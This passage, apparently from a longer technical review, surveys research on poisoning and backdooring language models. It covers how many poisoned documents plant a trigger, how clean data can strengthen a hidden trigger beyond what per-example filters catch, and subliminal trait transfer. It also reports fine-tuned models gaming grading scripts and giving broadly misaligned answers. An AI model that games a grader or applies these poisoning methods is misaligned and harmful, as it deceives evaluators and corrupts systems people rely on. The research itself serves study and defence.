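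A small weight change is also different from a simple rule. "Always give bad advice" is shorter in English than "always give bad medical advice", but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the length of a description depends on the language used. The size of a weight change similarly depends on how the network represents its features. In the two-feature example, making the narrow feature ten times as strong doesn't change which models are possible, because a weight a tenth as large produces the same output. But it reduces the spillover from the smallest weight change from 0.9 to about 0.08. The smallest change in the original example is broad because of how strongly that network represents general misbehavior, regardless of how long the rule is in words.

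The theory takes the strength of each feature as given, so it can't explain why general misbehavior is such a strong feature. Soligo and colleagues found that the general direction has more influence than the narrow one on the model's behavior on pretraining data, which suggests that the model uses it widely. One possible explanation is that bad traits tend to appear together in pretraining text. But Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the subspace could also come from that later training. Looking for it in the same model just after pretraining would help settle where it comes from.

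## Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

A few hundred bad examples can make up most of a fine-tuning dataset but only a tiny share of a pretraining dataset, which contains billions of words of clean text. If clean text dilutes the poison, the effect should depend on the poison's share of the data, and larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. Otherwise, the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents, and the number needed may not grow with the size of the model.

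Earlier researchers mostly assumed that the share matters, and typically poisoned about 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, far more than most attackers could plausibly get into a training set.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training. They trained each version with three random seeds, making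 72 models in total.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because text was clearly degraded at that point.

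No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 documents, while 250 were enough at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled about 420,000 tokens. The perplexity figures below are approximate readings from curves in the summary published by Anthropic, which took part in the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training | Documents needed to match the 600-million model's share |
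|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 | 5,400 |

The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, even though poisoned documents made up the largest share of its training data. If clean data diluted the poison, its backdoor should have been the strongest. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

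In the main comparison, the larger models also train on more clean text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs with half and twice as much text help separate the two effects. At 600 million parameters, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150–250 poisoned documents whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The amount of text made similarly little difference for the 2-billion-parameter model. But these runs vary the clean data only fourfold, and only in the two smallest models, so they don't rule out that model size offsets some dilution over the full range.

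The figure of 250 isn't special either, since Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents. In the two largest models, the backdoor began to appear after about 100–125 documents, so the runs with 100 may have had slightly too few to succeed.

### What changes the number required

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed pretraining from a halfway checkpoint of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

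Another test used checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, with the same learning rate for each. All three models learned the backdoor after about four batches of only poisoned documents, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had little effect on how quickly they learned it.

Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so a batch contains about 100 poisoned examples at 10% poison and about 500 at 50%, but either batch updates the weights only once. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, but they leave testing this to further work. The effect appeared only at high densities, which an attacker scattering documents across the web is unlikely to reach.

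The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50–90 poisoned examples to switch languages on more than 80% of triggered prompts, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That many examples make up 5–9% of the smallest dataset but under 0.1% of the largest. The learning rate affected the number required far more than dataset size did. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number from 90 to 20.

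Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They used an automated search to find a formula for the success rate:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The exact formula is not reliable, since many others would fit the same points, but it shows why the title of the paper calls the number "near-constant".

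The makeup of the Llama datasets limits how far this result generalizes. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model was meant to refuse. The data they increased a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which have little to do with the trigger or refusals. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated clean data hardly weakens the poisoning, but not that this holds for all clean data. Clarke and colleagues found that some clean data even strengthens the poisoning, a result discussed in the next section.

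The order of training also matters. When the poisoned examples came first, later clean fine-tuning eventually brought the Llama backdoor's success rate close to zero. At a constant learning rate, placing 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked well, but placing 20 there did not. Yet 20 were enough to install a backdoor at the start. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference.

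Backdoors from pretraining also faded under further clean training, but slowly. In one run, the backdoor's success rate in Pythia fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps. The model's responses to phrases that only resembled the trigger disappeared much sooner, so clean training made the backdoor more precise for a time. Backdoors that worked almost perfectly at first faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, but only three mixtures were tested, which is too few to show a pattern.

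### More complex behaviors and later training

Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviors in models of up to 13 billion parameters and did not give the models realistic safety training afterward. Anthropic's summary therefore leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed two of these limits with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They poisoned the pretraining data so that a trigger would make the model take a harmful action on a user's computer. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. This training included safety examples and reinforcement learning. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens in the main runs. They counted a prompt as a success if the harmful action appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

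| Parameters | Success with a trigger found in ordinary requests | Success with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the differences between the rows can't come from the number or share of poisoned documents.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare trigger and a single seed. At a share of 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents, success fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. The gibberish experiment used 250 documents, but they were much longer, so the total number of poisoned tokens was about the same. So 250 documents are not enough for every behavior. But this experiment does not contradict the claim that the required number stays nearly constant as clean data grows, because the amount of clean text was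 fixed and the number and share of poisoned documents fell together.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. It found that the number determined whether the model learned a harmful triggered action. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples were never enough, even when they made up nearly half the data. The required number therefore varies a great deal with the behavior and the training method, even where the amount of clean data hardly affects it.

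### Loss of quality on clean text

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison harms a model's predictions of ordinary text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with various shares of poison, which again taught the models to produce gibberish or switch languages after a trigger. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same design and schedule, then compared the two on clean text at the same point in training. The results roughly followed a power law:

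(perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a was generally not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

A simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. Training on a mixture minimizes

(1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poison loss

Suppose the model has one weight, and let w₀ be its best value for clean data. Let h be the curvature of the clean loss at w₀ and g the slope of the poison loss there. For small ε, the best weight for the mixture is

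w ≈ w₀ − ε × g/h

The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small shift increases it only in proportion to the square of the shift:

increase in clean loss ≈ ½ × h × (ε × g/h)² = ε² × g²/(2h)

For example, if the clean loss is w²/2 and the poison loss is (w − 1)²/2, the best weight for the mixture is ε, and the clean loss rises by ε²/2. Raising the poisoned share from 1% to 2% quadruples this increase, from 0.00005 to 0.0002. With many weights, g becomes a list of slopes and h a matrix of curvatures, but the increase still grows as ε².

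If training stops before reaching the minimum, the clean loss still has a slope, which can add a term proportional to ε. But as long as the losses are smooth enough to write as power series, only whole-number powers can appear. Halder and colleagues conclude that a true fractional exponent needs a different mechanism.

Their mechanism depends on rare examples that carry a lot of information. Suppose the probability that a clean example carries a signal larger than u falls as u^(−q), with q above 1. To limit the influence of extreme examples, the learner cuts every signal off at a level τ. A low cutoff discards useful information, which causes an error of about τ^(−(q − 1)). A high cutoff lets poison pull harder, which causes an error of about ετ. The two are equal when τ is about ε^(−1/q), and squaring the resulting error gives

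increase in clean loss ≈ constant × ε^(2 − 2/q)

When q is 3, the exponent is 4/3, so reducing the poisoned share tenfold reduces the damage about 22-fold, compared with 100-fold under the smooth theory.

### Two limits that give different exponents

That calculation assumes plenty of clean examples for every weight. Halder and colleagues also solve a regression in which each example carries information about only one weight, and they vary φ, the number of weights per training example. The exponent depends on whether φ or ε becomes small first.

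| | φ shrinks first, then ε | φ stays fixed while ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples for each weight | A very large number | A limited number |
| Effect of poison | A small error, about ετ, in every weight | A large error, about τ, in a few weights |
| Contribution to the loss | (ετ)² | ετ² |
| Exponent with the best cutoff | 2 − 2/q | q/(q + 2) |
| Exponent when q = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exponent when q = 3 | 1.33 | 0.6 |

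The two limits do not commute. With 100 examples for each weight (φ = 0.01), poisoning 10% of the data gives each weight about ten poisoned examples and 90 clean ones, which slightly biases every weight. If 0.01% is poisoned, only about one weight in a hundred receives any poison, but a single poisoned example can change that weight a lot. Simulations matched both exponents. When q was 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1 to 0.5 as φ increased.

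An exponent measured at high shares of poison may therefore be misleading at very low shares. If q is above about 1.24, damage to clean text shrinks more slowly at low shares than extrapolating from high shares would suggest.

The link between this regression and language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues propose that training time acts as the cutoff, because a model learns some directions in its weights so slowly that training ends before it has learned them. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found evidence that these slow directions are as common as the theory requires. But they also have to assume that training stops at about the point where the fractional exponent should appear.

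Their formula for language models also provides a simpler explanation for some of the data. For a fixed training time, it adds terms proportional to ε and to ε². Over a limited range of shares, this sum can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, even without rare informative examples. The sum can't produce an exponent below 1, but Halder and colleagues report that the exponent in smaller models started near 1 and fell during training. They derive exponents below 1 by letting training time grow as ε shrinks, whereas their experiments compared different shares at the same training time. The results for smaller models therefore lack a convincing explanation.

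### Why a backdoor can depend on a count and clean quality on a share

The results on backdoors and on clean text agree if the two outcomes depend on different weights. Suppose a model has one weight that all text uses and another that only triggered text uses. Clean data pulls the shared weight toward 0 and poison pulls it toward 1, as in the example with an exponent of 2, so it settles at ε. Clean data leaves the trigger weight alone, as in the spam filter described earlier, and each poisoned example moves it 1% of the remaining distance from 0 to 1. With 250 poisoned examples, the result is:

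| Training examples | Poisoned share | Shared weight | Increase in clean loss | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.0003 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.00025 | 0.00000003 | 0.92 |

Using a hundred times as much data reduces the damage to clean text by a factor of 10,000 but leaves the backdoor equally strong. With 100 poisoned examples, the trigger weight would reach only 0.63, so a behavior that needed a weight of 0.8 would fail with 100 examples and work with 250, whatever the size of the dataset.

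The experiments show the same separation between the two outcomes. In the gibberish experiment, perplexity without the trigger stayed low throughout training. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

Some unwanted behaviors have no trigger, so clean text can oppose them directly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on data that included planted discussions favoring one of two named entities. A clean model with 65 million parameters preferred the favored entity 55.3% of the time. That rate rose by 3.0 percentage points when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. Ordinary text about the same entities probably counteracts this preference, so one would expect the share to matter here. These results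 don't prove that it does, because within one model size the number of poisoned documents rises with the share.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a classifier in which the poisoned share affects the backdoor too. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to the square of the share, much as in the smooth theory. The backdoor's success depends on the share times the square of the trigger's strength if the network's features are fixed, and on the share times the fourth power of that strength if the network learns them. In the gibberish experiment, the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. To compensate, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong with fixed features but 2.2 times as strong with learned ones. Small networks trained on images also needed weaker triggers when they learned their features.

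Seddik and Seddik offer this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it explains only part of the result, because Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for larger models. In the classifier, ordinary inputs vary somewhat in the direction of the trigger, so training on clean data counteracts the backdoor. The analysis also covers only the final minimum of the average loss, not how learning accumulates from one poisoned example to the next.

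Real language models probably fall between the classifier and the two-weight example. Backdoors fade under clean training, so clean text must affect the weights they use, if only slightly. If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, a larger dataset puts more clean text between them, which gives the backdoor more time to fade. This made little difference over the range that Souly and colleagues tested. With far more clean text, the backdoor could fade faster than the poisoned documents strengthen it, and an attack would then need more of them.

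## How the rest of the training data changes what an example teaches

In the gibberish experiment, adding more clean text made little difference to the backdoor, but in other experiments clean data has greatly weakened or strengthened the effect of poisoned examples. The rest of a dataset helps determine which weights an example changes, so a model can learn different things from the same example in different datasets.

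The clearest case involves lists of numbers that carry a trait from one language model to another.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can acquire a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model with a system prompt telling it to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. This works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

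Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. A system prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations by roughly a fixed vector. That vector makes the teacher favor cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which makes it favor cats too. A student with a different base model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't teach it a vector for cats.

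When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned vector removed more than half of the trait. The vector accounts for much but not all of the effect in the models they studied. It also helps predict which traits transfer, since students generally acquired a preference for an animal only if adding that animal's vector to the original model could produce the preference directly.

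The optimizer also affects whether the trait transfers. Students acquired it when trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even though the training loss was similar. Blank and colleagues traced this to a small fraction of the LoRA parameters, whose very large gradients outweigh a weak but consistent push toward the teacher's vector under plain gradient descent. Adam scales those gradients down. When the researchers froze these parameters and trained the rest at a uniform rate, the trait transferred without Adam. They mention parallel work in which plain gradient descent succeeded after careful tuning, but they could not reproduce it.

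Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer is strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanishes when all the weights are trained. Transfer also depends heavily on context. One student, trained with Qwen's default system prompt, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals with that prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Even a standard system prompt can act as a trigger if every training example contains it.

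### A backdoor that needs clean data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. Without the German instruction, the same model wrote lists for users with other names or no name.

A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

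The extra training steps don't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German answers, though Clarke and colleagues ran this control only for the largest mixture. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the effect.

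They found the same pattern in three other settings.

| Behavior | Trigger | Rate with trigger, poisoned data only | Rate with trigger, clean data added | Rate without trigger, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona, from archaic bird names | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers, from examples of cheating on tasks | A system prompt about passing a grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
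| Classifying a digit as 7 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The bird-name experiment added up to 20,000 clean examples to the 600 archaic ones described earlier. The clean examples gave names from the same 19th-century book that are still in use. Another language model classified whether each answer showed a 19th-century persona. A human rater checked 220 of the answers it had counted as showing one and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%, so the true rates are probably lower than those in the table. But the same model also scored the models trained without clean data, so overcounting alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

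In the misalignment experiment, every training set had 970 examples. The poisoned examples showed the model gaming the stated grading criterion of a small task, under a system prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. The original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the grading-script prompt, and training on poisoned examples alone hardly changed that rate. Replacing 776 of the poisoned examples with clean ones more than doubled the rate compared with training on poisoned examples alone.

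The image experiment shows most clearly how clean data changes what mislabeled examples teach. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and labeled 7. The training set also contained correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then called 83.5% of new images of 0 to 4 a 7 even without the patch, so it had mostly connected the wrong label to the digits themselves. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch ruled out that connection, and the network connected the label to the patch instead. The patch then made it call images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 a 7 too, although none of the poisoned images showed those digits.

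The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. Adding 9,000 correct images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the backdoor's success to 6.2%. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers gave 0%. In the bird experiment, modern names for the same birds worked better than names of other birds, and general instructions had no effect. Less resemblance was needed in the misalignment experiment, where one general instruction dataset raised the rate to 9.7%, while math problems left it at 6.0%.

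### A regression with a task and a trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a ridge regression on two features, the task and the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so the data can't show which one the trait belongs to, and the penalty on large weights determines which one the model links it to. The task is a strong feature because it covers the whole request and the format of the answer, while the trigger is only a name, so the model can fit the trait with a smaller weight on the task. The same was true of the general feature in the earlier example of code and cooking.

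A student trained only on poisoned lists thus connects German with continuing lists of numbers. Ordinary questions don't involve that task, so the trait doesn't show in its answers. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, so when they are included, that connection fits the data badly and the student learns to connect the trait with the trigger instead.

To work out how much shifts, let the full trait have size 1. The student attributes a part t to the task and a part L to the trigger, which leaves an error of e = 1 − t − L on each poisoned example. The regression minimizes

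n_p·e² + (a + q·n_c)·t² + c·L²

The symbols are:

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones.
- q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt without the trigger.
- a is the strength of the penalty on the task's contribution, and c is the strength of the penalty on the trigger's. Both are in units of examples, and a is much smaller than c because the task is the stronger feature.

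At the minimum, n_p·e, (a + q·n_c)·t and c·L are all equal. Writing e and t in terms of L and using e + t + L = 1 gives

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the trait that appears on ordinary questions containing the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
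| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |

Clarke and colleagues chose the values of a and c for illustration, so only the pattern is meaningful. Clean data raises L, but it can't make up for having too few poisoned examples. If q is 0, clean data has no effect.

For a training set of fixed size, L is highest at an intermediate share of poison. In the experiments with 30,000 lists, German answers also peaked in between, at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none were. But the formula puts the peak at 50% when the clean data match perfectly. A peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.18, which seems low for lists written in the same format. A repeat of the experiment peaked at 35%, so the exact location is uncertain.

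Measurements of activations in two students support this account. Instructing the original model to answer in German moves its activations by 736 units. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, activations moved 100 units in the same direction on prompts with Michael and 51 on prompts with other names. This student had learned a weak general shift toward German that never showed in its answers. In a student trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, activations moved 600 units in the German direction on prompts with Michael, but almost at right angles to that direction on prompts with other names.

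The formula leaves several results unexplained:

- It predicts that poisoned data alone never teaches the backdoor, however much there is. Gemma-3-4B began to learn it from about 50,000 poisoned lists and answered Michael in German every time after training on 200,000.
- It has no place for when the trigger is added. When Clarke and colleagues inserted the name only after the teacher had written its lists, 30,000 poisoned lists taught Qwen3-8B the backdoor without clean data.
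- It ignores batches. With only 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean ones lowered the rate once the average batch held less than one poisoned list.
- It predicts that more data of both kinds always helps. With a misaligned teacher, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists gave a misalignment rate of 70%, but 150,000 of each gave 26%.
- It doesn't include the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, the German backdoor never appeared, and the archaic bird names produced a weak persona that didn't depend on the name.

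Clarke and colleagues also trained all of Gemma's weights instead of a LoRA correction. All nine models trained this way learned to answer Michael in German, which is evidence against Nief and colleagues' view that LoRA produces subliminal learning. Six of the nine lost the behavior as training continued, so LoRA may still make the behavior more stable.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

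Useful training data often contains flaws that are hard to remove. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in all capital letters. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals.

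Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code, prevented most of the broad misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behavior.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training on them changes the model's general behavior less. This fits the linear theory of fine-tuning, in which smaller surprises change the weights less. In their experiments, a prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors reduced misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

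Another process can produce similar results. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that when a model is trained with the same prompt throughout, even an arbitrary one, the traits it learns may not appear when the prompt is absent. The model has learned the traits but connected them to the prompt. This can suppress wanted traits as well. Tan and colleagues' neutral prompt failed to reduce misalignment, so this process probably doesn't explain all of their results. It still matters for safety because the model retains the behavior.

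In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues show that the behavior often returns. They trained GPT-4.1 on the 90 biographical facts about Hitler, mixed with ordinary examples, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this prompt, seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in some models. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar prompts undid its effect.

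Later work also finds that resemblance to the training prompt matters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the behavior when they produce activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes negated versions of the training prompt that often still caused misaligned answers.

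It also matters which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When another model had written the answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's responses to general questions were misaligned with that prompt present. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself under the same prompt, the rate was 11.6%, and related prompts had no effect, unlike in the first case. This fits the idea that less surprising data changes a model less.

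Mixing in good data can hide misalignment in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. Raising the share of insecure code to 90% increased the rate under that prompt only to 25.0%.

These results also qualify the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on that data looked aligned on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar educational framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

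### Where to put the clean examples

Clean examples can limit a behavior or tie it more closely to a prompt, depending on the prompts they are paired with. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied training sets in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as useful historical context with dangerous advice about extreme sports. The other 5% were clean, showing only the wanted trait.

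They put the inoculation prompt on the flawed examples and varied ordinary prompts on the clean ones. They also repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of training. This reduced the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts in all six setups, compared with putting the inoculation prompt on every example, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait. Mistaking flawed examples for clean ones made the unwanted trait more common under ordinary prompts, while mistaking clean examples for flawed ones had little effect under those prompts.

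The unwanted trait still appeared when the inoculation prompt was present. To weaken it, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the flawed answers under that prompt with clean ones. The trait declined roughly in proportion to the share replaced, so replacing half of the flawed answers cut it by about half. Correctly labeled messages containing the odd string similarly weakened the spam filter's backdoor.

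Experiments with different kinds of clean data gave these results:

| Clean data | Effect when the trigger is present | Effect when it is absent | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | Little change | Behavior stays absent | Gibberish backdoor (Souly and colleagues) |
| Same task without the trigger | Large increase | Behavior stays absent | German number lists (Clarke and colleagues) |
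| General instructions without the trigger | Little change or a slight increase | Falls to about the original model's level | Risky financial advice (Clarke and colleagues) |
| Same task with the trigger | Falls roughly in proportion to the clean share | Stays low on average | Flawed advice and other traits (Dymkiewicz and colleagues) |

The financial advice experiment shows how much a trigger can matter. Training on 1,500 examples of risky advice without a trigger made 19–25% of the model's answers misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions reduced this to 3.4–6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. When the risky examples carried the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the rate under that prompt was 49–54% even with the same instructions added. That prompt is itself an instruction to be malicious, which may account for part of the rate. But a meaningless tag also worked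 as a trigger, with a misalignment rate of about 40% when there were 6,000 risky examples.

Clean examples train the model against the unwanted behavior on whatever features they share with the poisoned ones. The model can still connect the behavior to a feature that only the poisoned examples have, but if there is no such feature, the clean data mostly dilutes them. Consistent with this, Schrodi and colleagues, as cited by Clarke and colleagues, found that in ordinary subliminal learning, which has no special trigger, taking a quarter of the data from a teacher without the trait nearly eliminated the trait's transfer.

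### Judging examples one at a time

One way to define an example's effect is to compare a model trained with it to one trained without it. This effect depends on the rest of the training data. In the regression, adding 5,000 poisoned lists to an otherwise empty training set raises L from 0 to 0.03, while adding them to 100,000 clean lists raises it from 0 to 0.76. The clean lists alone leave L at 0, so the backdoor can't be divided into separate contributions from the two sets.

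A filter that checks each list would find only numbers. A developer who trained a test model on the poisoned lists alone would also find nothing wrong. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would reveal more, but only if the test prompts include the trigger. Features that distinguish one data source from another, such as a name, a template or a system prompt, are natural candidates for the trigger.

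Such a backdoor could also arise by accident. Clarke and colleagues give the example of training one model on the outputs of several specialized ones. If the model that supplied the legal answers had an unwanted trait, legal questions could become the trigger, and the other models' outputs would serve as the clean data. Their experiments used specially constructed data and tested two small language models and the image classifier, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

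## Whether larger models are more or less sensitive to small data

Clarke and colleagues tested language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the gibberish experiment stopped at 13 billion. Companies deploy much larger models, so it matters whether sensitivity to small data grows or shrinks with size. At least four quantities are involved:

- **Examples needed:** how many bad answers a model has to see before it gives similar ones.
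- **Breadth:** how far the behavior spreads to subjects outside the training data.
- **Share needed:** what fraction of the training data has to be bad.
- **Effort to correct:** how many good examples remove the behavior again.

The question about share is the simplest to answer. For simple backdoors planted in pretraining, the share of poisoned documents needed fell as models grew, because the number needed stayed nearly constant while the datasets grew. The other three questions need separate evidence, and the trends don't all go in the same direction.

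### Learning more from each example

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger language models learn faster from text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a larger model has a lower loss after the same number of training tokens and needs fewer tokens and updates to reach a given loss.

A standard formula for pretraining loss shows where the saving comes from:

loss = floor + A/N^α + B/D^β

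Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Suppose the goal is a loss 0.3 above the floor. If the size term is 0.2 for a small model and 0.1 for a large one, the data term has to fall to 0.1 for the small model but only to 0.2 for the large one. When β is about 0.5, halving the data term takes four times as many tokens, so the small model needs four times as many tokens as the large one. If its size term were above 0.3, no number of tokens would be enough.

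In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied what small models fail to learn even with unlimited data. They trained simple networks on a mixture of regression tasks, some common and some rare. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much of that task's variation it explains. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N most useful features.

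For example, suppose the usefulness of the i-th best common feature is 1/i². The usefulness of the weakest feature is then 0.01 in a network of width 10 and 0.0001 in a network of width 100. A rare task that makes up 0.25% of the data and needs a single feature of variance 1 gives that feature a usefulness of 0.0025. This is above the wide network's weakest feature but below the narrow network's, so the wide network keeps the rare feature while the narrow one uses all its width for the common tasks.

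Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned the task each time it returned, then forgot it before it appeared again. Wide networks retained some of what they had learned and built on it. Once a network has learned the common tasks well, those tasks produce only weak updates, which leave the features of rare tasks intact. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added new tasks to the pretraining data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

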